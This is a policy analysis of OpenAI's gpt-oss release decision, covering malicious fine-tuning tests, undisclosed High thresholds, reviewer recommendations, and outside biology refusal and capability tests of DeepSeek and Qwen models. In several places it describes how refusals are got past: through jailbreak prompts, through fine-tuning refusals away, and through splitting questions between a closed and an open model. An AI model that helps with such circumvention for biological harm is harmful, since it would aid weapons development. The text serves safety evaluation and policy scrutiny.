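The experiment did not include an uplift study, so nobody observed novices using the retrained model. Most of the tests were proxy benchmarks for steps that the researchers believed would hold an attacker back. The low debugging scores are reassuring only if an attacker has to rely on gpt-oss for debugging. OpenAI's closed models generally answered the harmless troubleshooting questions, and o3 did better on them than gpt-oss. An attacker could ask o3 innocent-looking questions about a failed experiment and use gpt-oss for questions that o3 would refuse, but OpenAI tested each model only on its own.

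## gpt-oss: from test results to the decision to release

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's planned open-weight models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. When OpenAI released them on 5 August, it based its case on two findings about biology. The first, on absolute risk, was that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after malicious fine-tuning. The second, on marginal risk, was that publishing the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do.

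OpenAI's rules required only the first finding. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It lists three main ways safeguards can stop malicious users: the model reliably refuses, monitors catch the misuse, or only trusted people get access. Someone who has the weights can get around all three, so a High rating would in practice have ruled out the release.

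OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that the model was below the High threshold. The group makes recommendations, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision, but that their paper alone does not establish how risky the release was.

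### Why the comparison with o3 mattered

OpenAI defines High capability by what a model lets novices do, but it did not observe any novices using gpt-oss. It relied on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group considers these scores alongside other evidence and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials, but OpenAI reports no such studies for gpt-oss.

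OpenAI had already classed o3 as below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the company's biology tests. If OpenAI was right about o3, and if the tests measure the relevant capabilities, gpt-oss was below High too. The first finding therefore depends partly on OpenAI's earlier judgement about o3.

METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory protocols. o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, the newer debugging test, which OpenAI added after reviewers raised concerns about ProtocolQA.

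The fine-tuned gpt-oss had the same pattern of results against the human baselines. It scored above them on long-form questions and virology, and on tacit knowledge if compared with an individual specialist, but it scored below the experts on both debugging tests. OpenAI has not published how it combines such results into a rating. The table shows the outcome of applying four possible rules to the five tests, with the human baselines as pass marks.

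| Possible rule for rating a model High | o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| It beats the experts on at least one test | High | High |
| It beats the experts on most tests | High | High |
| It beats the experts on every test | Below High | Below High |
| It beats the experts on both debugging tests | Below High | Below High |

OpenAI classed o3 as below High, so it cannot have used either of the first two rules with these pass marks. It may have used higher pass marks or no fixed rule. But if the expert baselines mattered as much as OpenAI's reports suggest, both models stayed below High because of their debugging results.

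There is a good argument for giving debugging so much weight, since experiments often fail and a novice who cannot find out why will probably get stuck, however well the model answers other questions. But ProtocolQA may be a poor measure of this skill. At least one outside reviewer recommended removing it from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test provided a signal the other tests did not and that dropping it would leave a major gap.

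The refusal was reasonable, since an imperfect test of a crucial skill is better than none. It also had a large effect on the result, because before TroubleshootingBench existed, ProtocolQA was the only test on which o3 did not beat the experts. METR adds that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI was right to correct the test, but the correction shows how much the rating could depend on the details of one benchmark.

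In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. The threshold for High therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent. Wallace and colleagues mention the ChatGPT agent decision as a reason to examine gpt-oss's biology closely, but they chose o3 as their closed-model baseline and did not include ChatGPT agent. Its scores on the same tests would have shown roughly how far gpt-oss was from a model that OpenAI considered dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

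gpt-oss scored clearly below o3 only on the two debugging tests, a considerable gap if debugging is the skill that matters.

A margin below the threshold is also less reassuring for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if better elicitation later reveals more capability. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI Lab Watch newsletter objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI nevertheless applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to o3, which it could have withdrawn after release.

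Tse and colleagues propose a lower threshold for open-weight models. OpenAI's fine-tuning partly had the same effect, because it raised the score that OpenAI compared with the threshold, but it did not allow for improvements that attackers might find later.

### What METR was asked to review

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and private details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. The draft described preliminary experiments on o4-mini, a closed model, so the reviewers could still influence the experiments on gpt-oss. At their suggestion, OpenAI added the training data on debugging and tried stronger scaffolding.

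METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, aimed at better elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI can fairly say that outside experts improved its method, but not that METR endorsed the release.

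METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison of the published paper with an earlier draft because OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked it to. The comparison was part of a discussion of how OpenAI decides that a model is High. Its removal left readers with less evidence about that decision, which was the hardest part of the case to check.

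### The thresholds OpenAI did not disclose

METR had asked OpenAI, as a matter of high urgency, to state and justify clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

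Pre-registering a threshold means writing down, before seeing the results, which results would lead to which conclusion. This stops people from changing the threshold once they know the model's score. Suppose a company decides in May that 40% on a certain test means High. If its new model scores 41% in July, managers who want to release it cannot argue that they had meant 45%. But this protects the public only if someone outside the company can see what it wrote in May.

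METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. It recognises that this is difficult when a developer adds a new test, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, developers could update their thresholds regularly and show each version to the public or to outside reviewers before using it.

OpenAI published the expert baselines for its tests and calls the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold, but it has not published the rule for combining the tests or said firmly which baselines count as thresholds. Publishing the rule would hardly help an attacker. A company worried about committing itself to a bad rule, since some tests prove misleading, could change the rule openly and explain why. OpenAI also promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions, and the combining rule is an important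 part of that reasoning.

### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI and METR count the adopted recommendations differently.

| Recommendations | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| From all reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 |
| Those that the reviewers marked as highly urgent, by OpenAI's count | 12 | 9 |
| From METR, by OpenAI's count as METR reports it | 17 | 9 |
| From METR, by METR's own table | 17 | 8 |
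| METR's highly urgent ones, by METR's own table | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI counts nine recommendations as carried out and METR counts eight, probably because they differ on METR's sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear High criteria. OpenAI lists it as carried out, while METR considers it only partly addressed and does not count it.

The other totals are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five. But METR marked six of its own as highly urgent, out of 12 urgent ones in total, which leaves six urgent recommendations to come from those five. Another reviewer may have marked one of METR's suggestions as urgent. OpenAI's appendix also describes ten adopted recommendations rather than 11, perhaps because one entry combines two.

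By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of six on additional tests. It also declined to run every test with software that picks the best of several answers, saying it had tried such methods elsewhere and expected little gain. The review therefore made the fine-tuning more thorough but did less to widen the range of skills OpenAI measured.

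### The comparison with rival open models

For the second finding, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It mainly used R1-0528 at first, and added the other two after they came out partway through the testing.

The late additions, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, strengthened OpenAI's case considerably. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, finished its assessment before they appeared. It compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with only one rival, R1-0528, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons and concluded that the two newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The claim that gpt-oss was roughly level with the best open models therefore depends on OpenAI's later work. OpenAI does not say what it would have decided if R1-0528 had remained the strongest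 rival.

Wallace and colleagues report these results for the fine-tuned version on OpenAI's four tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the rivals |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long-form biorisk questions | No clear difference from any of the three |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly ahead of all three |

OpenAI concludes that gpt-oss may add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. This is a fair summary of the four tests together, but the tests are not equally important to OpenAI's argument. Weak debugging kept gpt-oss below the High threshold in the first finding, yet the second finding showed that debugging was also its clearest lead over other open models. If a lack of debugging skill is what holds attackers back, that lead should count for more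 than a tie on tacit knowledge.

The lead was still modest in practical terms. gpt-oss remained below the expert threshold on both debugging tests, and 52 protocols are too few to measure its lead precisely. The results support the claim that gpt-oss added little, though less firmly than a count of tests suggests.

### Which way the unequal testing biases the result

In its own tests, OpenAI did not give the three rival models a browser or extra training in biology. It tried to get around their refusals with specially worded requests, called jailbreak prompts, instead of training the models not to refuse.

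These differences favour gpt-oss, so they make the release look more significant than it was. If a rival scores 70% on the tacit knowledge test without a browser and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 76% with one, gpt-oss seems to add six points. But the browser raised gpt-oss's score by about eight points, and if it helped the rival as much, the rival would score 78% and gpt-oss would add nothing on this test. Wallace and colleagues accept that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. They point out that a rival that outscores gpt-oss despite these disadvantages is very probably more capable.

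OpenAI also made two comparisons on more equal terms. It compared the released version of gpt-oss, without a browser, to the unmodified rivals, and at least one rival scored about as well or better on most of the tests. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a research service that seems to be based on R1 with a browser, to estimate how much such additions could improve an open model.

Two models with equal scores before fine-tuning may not be equally dangerous after it, because one might learn more from the same training or be much easier to run. Wallace and colleagues say their scores leave out both ease of fine-tuning and ease of use. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre chip, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs many. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that misuse is concentrated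 among well-resourced groups. More people can run and fine-tune a smaller model with the same scores.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so its study did not measure the absolute level of risk from open models, including how dangerous a modified Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking could be. If either would have crossed the High threshold after the same fine-tuning, open models already posed more danger than OpenAI's tests showed, and gpt-oss added even less to it. The unequal testing therefore makes OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss's marginal risk more conservative.

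### How small steps add up

The second finding does not rule out the "boiling frog" problem, also called ratcheting, in which small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 24% on a debugging test, and five developers in turn publish models that score 27%, 30%, 33%, 36% and 39%. Each release adds only three points, but the fifth model is 15 points above the starting point and has passed the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as an expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

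Measurement error makes ratcheting harder to notice. For two models that score about 30%, the number of questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is roughly

*n* = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.8 / *d*)².

Detecting a difference of three points between two models requires about 3,700 questions, while detecting a difference of 15 points requires only about 150. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same questions. If each new model scored three points higher than the last, five developers in a row could therefore report in good faith, on any biology test that OpenAI used, that their model was within noise of the previous one. A comparison with the model at the start of the series would reveal the total gain of 15 points. Developers could compare each new model with one fixed older model, such as R1-0528, as well as with the newest rivals.

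Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that if developers of open-weight models consider only marginal risk, a series of releases could ratchet the frontier up to High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They say developers should consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues give a similar warning, and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend warrants a different release threshold.

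OpenAI followed its own advice in one important respect. It asked whether gpt-oss was below the High threshold before asking what the model added to existing open models, and did not use the second finding to excuse a failure on the first. The weakness of this approach is that the High threshold has to stop small increases in risk from accumulating across releases, and outsiders cannot see exactly where it is. They would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept it in place for the next release or raised it as competitors' models improved.

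gpt-oss soon became part of the baseline for another developer, when Meta used it in September 2025 to help justify publishing Code World Model. That model did not raise the frontier, so this was not a turn of the ratchet, but a slightly stronger model could have used much the same argument.

### For and against a marginal standard

Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company can do little once an open model is out. OpenAI controls only whether to publish the model, so it makes sense to ask how much risk publishing would add.

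OpenAI could not intervene once gpt-oss was released, which is also a reason to give absolute risk more weight. If OpenAI had misjudged where gpt-oss stood relative to the High threshold, it could not have corrected the mistake. And if rival developers had misjudged their own models, OpenAI would have brought their mistake into its own decision by relying on the marginal comparison.

Supporters of open release can add that the public gains from each new model, but those gains, like the risks, should be judged by what the model adds to those already available. OpenAI mentions health advice where privacy or cost makes a closed service impractical, and reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. If Kimi K2 already gives an attacker most of what gpt-oss does, though, it may give a clinic much of it too. OpenAI could reply that gpt-oss is far cheaper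 to run, which helps clinics but also attackers.

Comparing a new model with only its best rival also misses what people can do with several models together. OpenAI found that no open model was consistently best on the biology tests. Suppose an existing model and a new one each solve 30 of 100 troubleshooting problems, and only 20 of these are the same. Their scores are equal, but someone who consults both has access to solutions for 40 problems instead of 30. They would still have to work out which answers to trust. Counting the problems that only the new model can solve would better measure what its release adds.

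As with Meta's Framework, a marginal-risk standard lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a related clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release. OpenAI did not need that clause for gpt-oss because it had rated the model below High. The clause could matter much more for a later open model that is rated High but resembles one people can already download.

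OpenAI's two-part argument has the right structure, because the company first judged the model to be below a fixed limit and then used marginal risk as a second check. The first part would have been much stronger if OpenAI had published a threshold.

### Whether later releases used the method

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would also test their models with malicious fine-tuning before publishing the weights. There is limited evidence that other developers have done this, and in 2026 Casper and colleagues still knew of no leading example besides gpt-oss.

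OpenAI's next open-weight release, in October 2025, was gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of gpt-oss versions that classify text according to a policy the user supplies. In its technical report, OpenAI compares them with the original gpt-oss models on baseline safety evaluations and links to the earlier fine-tuning study. OpenAI's framework did not necessarily require a new round of malicious fine-tuning, because a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one already rated below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant rise in capability.

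OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In August 2026 it was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The argument that justified releasing gpt-oss would be much harder to make for OpenAI's newer models, because the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models, including the cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards dangerous tasks.

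*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the method to open-weight models that learn from biological sequences rather than ordinary text. The developers of one, Evo 2, left some hazardous data out of its training, but the paper reports that fine-tuning might still recover some of the missing abilities. This outside study came after Evo 2 was published, so it could inform later releases but not the decision to publish Evo 2.

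By November 2026, malicious fine-tuning had at least entered a developer's written guidance. In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight releases. They would allow full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions. They also recommend releasing some models in stages, and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say in that account whether the evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

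## DeepSeek and Qwen: biology tests by outsiders after release

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of the public evidence on what such models can do in biology comes from outsiders who tested them after release. Those tests could inform later decisions, such as OpenAI's, but came too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 or Alibaba's to publish Qwen 3.

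### What DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. A later version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a safety report that draws on scores from April, about three months after the release. The report covers whether R1 gives unsafe answers, but not how much it knows about dangerous biology or whether it could help a novice. This fits the Future of Life Institute's finding in July 2025 that DeepSeek had reported no tests for dangerous capabilities.

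DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The topics it describes include terrorism, drug crime and cybercrime, but none is specifically about biological weapons. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions. When DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak prompts, the figure rose to 85.9%.

In DeepSeek's own chatbot service, which has a separate filter, R1's share of unsafe answers fell sharply, to 8.5% for ordinary questions and 4.3% for those with jailbreak prompts. The filter flags conversations that contain certain keywords, and another DeepSeek model, V3, then checks them against written rules. One rule forbids advice on making weapons, drugs or "controlled biochemicals". People who download R1 get the weights without this filter, and DeepSeek advises companies that build services on R1 to add a similar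 one.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. R1's safety score was 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it, far below the 83.0% of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 72B. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this test to requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tested R1 on six HarmBench categories that did not include copyright. R1 still gave harmful responses to 30% of the requests, so copyright requests can't be the whole explanation. In the category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the rate was 46.4%, compared with 3.6% for Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller open-weight model from Google. R1 was also significantly less safe in this category than V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model.

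The two percentages are consistent with a set of 28 requests, with 13 harmful responses from R1 and one from Gemma. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. But a set that small, with drug requests mixed in, gives only a rough idea of how R1 responds to biology requests.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4 Pro, slightly outperformed the open-weight Kimi and GLM models on three broad tests of knowledge and reasoning but trailed the leading closed models. Two of the tests, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, include biology questions, but both measure general academic ability and weren't designed to show whether a model is dangerous.

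The main published comparisons of Alibaba's Qwen models on dangerous biology also come from outsiders. Casper and colleagues knew of no case in which DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of its models before release.

### Anthropic's remark and Cisco's percentages

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a DeepSeek model had performed worst on the company's test of bioweapons questions. He did not identify the model or give any figures. Without the questions or scores, outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from missing refusals and how much from dangerous knowledge.

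The technology company Cisco separately reported HarmBench results for several models. R1 failed to block any of the harmful requests, while Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% of them and GPT-4o 86%. News coverage mentioned both tests, and Cisco's percentages then circulated online as if they were Anthropic's bioweapons results, although they covered many kinds of harm. All three models did equally badly in Cisco's chemical and biological category, so its test does not support the idea that DeepSeek was unusually weak at blocking harmful biology requests. It also doesn't contradict Amodei, because Anthropic used a different test.

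R1's three HarmBench results differ widely. The outside researchers found harmful responses to 30% of requests, DeepSeek's unfiltered score implies about 65%, and Cisco reported 100%. The testers differed in which requests they used, how they asked them, and how they graded the responses. DeepSeek found that a small grading model gave unreliable results and replaced it with GPT-4o. DeepSeek also found that R1's safety score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when the grader did not see the model's written reasoning, which anyone running a downloaded copy can read. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the testers describe how they obtained it.

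### BioTIER: refusals in biology across 52 models

SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied several of the tests used on gpt-oss, built a refusal test specifically for biology. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 542 requests, written by fifteen specialists with doctorates, to 52 models from ten developers. A model should refuse 398 of the requests, of which 249 concern the knowledge most likely to contribute to a catastrophe and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some touch on sensitive subjects.

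The researchers ran the test between April and July 2026 and sent each request ten times. Three other models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. The table shows how often selected models refused the dangerous requests.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Closed | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
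| GLM 5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max | Open | 30% to 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused least often of all 52 models. It also answered nearly all the harmless requests, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of them. The harmless requests that the strictest models refused were mostly close to dangerous topics, so these models were not refusing biology in general.

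Marshall and colleagues also examined how many more answers a person could get by trying several models. They counted a request as refused if a model declined it in at least seven of the ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests. Six models together answered 388, and the remaining models added none. A person who already had V3.1 could therefore get only nine more requests answered by using the other models.

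SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This conclusion depends on how good the open models' answers are, which BioTIER does not measure. It counts any answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is incomplete or wrong. The test also uses single questions without jailbreak prompts, so a model that scores well might still comply when a user tries a jailbreak or asks follow-up questions.

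The researchers repeated the test on four closed models in July, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all its refusals now came from a filter in Google's service. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. DeepSeek cannot make such changes to the copies of V3.1 that people have downloaded.

In a later run for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, the American developer Reflection gave the same requests to 13 open-weight models, including the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. These four models each refused at most 35.9% of the dangerous requests. Three other models, including gpt-oss-120b and Reflection's own Beam, refused more than 60%, so developers can release open-weight models that refuse considerably more often than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

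gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the dangerous requests in Reflection's run and 47.1% in SecureBio's, although the weights and the requests were the same. Reflection used different models as judges and made three attempts at each request instead of ten. Differences of this size between two organisations' figures may therefore come from the testing, and small differences between models deserve little weight.

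### CAISI's tests did not report on biology

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, dated 30 September 2025, summarises the first evaluation. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of "overtly malicious requests", compared with 8% for the American models.

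The summary gives no biology result. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) mentions phishing and malware as examples of the requests. It adds that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filter was not involved. Some of the 19 benchmarks were private, and the summary does not list them, so it is unclear from the summary whether CAISI tested biology. The 94% should therefore not be read as the rate at which DeepSeek's models help with biological weapons.

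In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged its overall capabilities about eight months behind the best models. According to Digital Today, the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas and put V4 Pro at a similar level to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) lists the areas as cyber, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics. The science questions may have included some biology, but biology was not a separate area, so the eight-month estimate doesn't show how far V4 Pro trails in biology, or whether it trails at all.

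### The Shanghai assessment of July 2025

Testers have to measure capability to find out how useful the models' answers might be. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models available by 10 July 2025, 13 with open weights and five closed. The lab used WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge that could be misused, and two tests on faulty laboratory protocols: 800 cases from BioLP-Bench and a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, which OpenAI had used in open-ended form.

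The lab also ran an early version of *SoSBench* with 600 harmful biology requests to measure how often each model refused. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | WMDP-Bio | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | 60.5% | not applicable |
| o4-mini (closed) | 45.1% | 64.8% | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 44.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
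| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 11.4% | 48.1% | 84.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 18.9% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 8.9% | 19.4% | 73.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2.3% | 46.3% | 71.6% | 74.0% |

All 18 models beat the experts on WMDP-Bio, so the test is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Even Qwen-2.5-7b, which is small enough to run on a home computer, scored 13 points above the experts. On ProtocolQA, the same model scored 19.4%, about what guessing would give on questions with five options. The expert score on WMDP-Bio is also a weak baseline because it comes from only two people, who could not look anything up.

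DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the highest ProtocolQA score of any model, within two or three correct answers of the experts on 108 questions. On BioLP-Bench, the other protocol test, it scored about half as well as the experts and less than half as well as o4-mini. One likely reason for the gap is that ProtocolQA lists possible fixes, while on BioLP-Bench the model has to find the fault itself. A novice with a failed experiment has no such list, so BioLP-Bench is probably closer to the help they would need. gpt-oss was also weakest at open-ended debugging.

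The lab gave the models no tools and did not fine-tune them. It also capped the length of answers from models without a reasoning mode, which may have lowered some of their scores. A determined user could therefore get more from the open-weight models than the scores show.

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that it could not rule out that most of the models were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. It said any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. The lab recommended stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone, but R1 and Qwen 3 had already been released.

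The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses five risks, including hacking and self-replication, but not biology, so it has no comparable biology results for later DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Why refusal and capability are separate findings

In the Shanghai results, Llama-3.1-8b and o4-mini refused about three-quarters of the harmful biology requests. But Llama-3.1-8b found the mistake in only 2.3% of the faulty protocols in BioLP-Bench, while o4-mini found it in 45.1%. DeepSeek-V3 refused far less often than o4-mini but was much worse at finding mistakes. A refusal rate shows how easily an ordinary user can get an answer, and a capability score suggests how useful that answer might be.

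Capability matters more than refusal rate in an open-weight model, because an attacker can train the refusals away. Both matter in a closed model, where users have to get past the refusals to reach the knowledge. If DeepSeek-V3.1 had refused as often as gpt-oss-120b, a casual user would have got far fewer dangerous answers, but the refusals would hardly have slowed a competent team. Low refusal rates still increase the risk somewhat, because they give the same access to people who don't know how to retrain a model.

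Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is, since testers usually mark a refused question as wrong. When SecureBio gave Claude Opus 4 a test on human pathogens, the model refused more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio therefore also scores models on only the questions they answer, though those questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

Refusals are a small problem in testing DeepSeek and Qwen. In Reflection's run of World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and only one of the other 12 models refused more often, so refusals can't have lowered most of the scores by much.

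### Results for the 2026 models

The newest scores for DeepSeek and Qwen come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for which Reflection ran SecureBio's tests on all 13 open-weight models. In April 2026, SecureBio had run the same or earlier versions of the tests on a pre-release copy of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. The table combines both sets of results. Reflection reports scores for different DeepSeek models on different tests.

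| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5, April | Qwen 3.8 Max | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test: common laboratory methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.0% | 47.7% (V4 Flash) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test: practical work with selected pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% (V4.1 Flash) |
| World-Class Biology: rare expert knowledge | 14% | 53.2% | 43.4% | 38.2% (V4 Pro) |

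DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts scored 21.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, which includes questions with images, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

These tests are much harder to pass by guessing than WMDP-Bio. In the molecular biology, pathogen and virology tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. Even with four statements there are 16 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP-Bio.

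The models are well above the expert baselines. All 13 open-weight models beat the approximate expert baseline on human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. A developer that used this baseline as a limit for open release would have had to withhold all 13.

The best open-weight models have also improved. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59.0% in molecular biology, more than 11 points above the score Meta reported for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. With 200 questions, chance alone would not usually produce a difference that large.

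Reflection asked these questions without giving the models any tools, and it gave no credit for answers that the length limit cut off. It did not fine-tune its rivals on biology. In a separate exercise, it gave them software and asked them to plan how to build a DNA sequence from shorter pieces. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed all the automatic checks in every attempt it completed. The exercise had only ten target sequences, and nobody built any DNA to test the plans.

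In the one small human trial that Reflection ran, most novices who used a model with high biology scores still wrote poor plans. Ten people without a science education used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and ten used Beam. Each had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, and a specialist graded the plans. Eight of the ten people who used Kimi K3 scored zero, although the model had the best score of the 13 models on both molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

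One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial is too small to support that conclusion firmly, and it had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much the models help beyond ordinary resources. It does show that a model can answer most questions on a test better than specialists while most novices who use it still produce nothing workable.

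### What the testers had at stake

Every organisation that tested these models had some interest in the results. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with DeepSeek, so it could benefit from warning that a free alternative is dangerous. It may also sincerely believe the warning, since it has long treated biological weapons as a serious risk. Amodei's remark is hard to rely on because nobody can check it.

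A government plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess foreign influence. In the press release for CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary said "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's measurements may be sound, but the government had a reason to emphasise results that made DeepSeek look bad.

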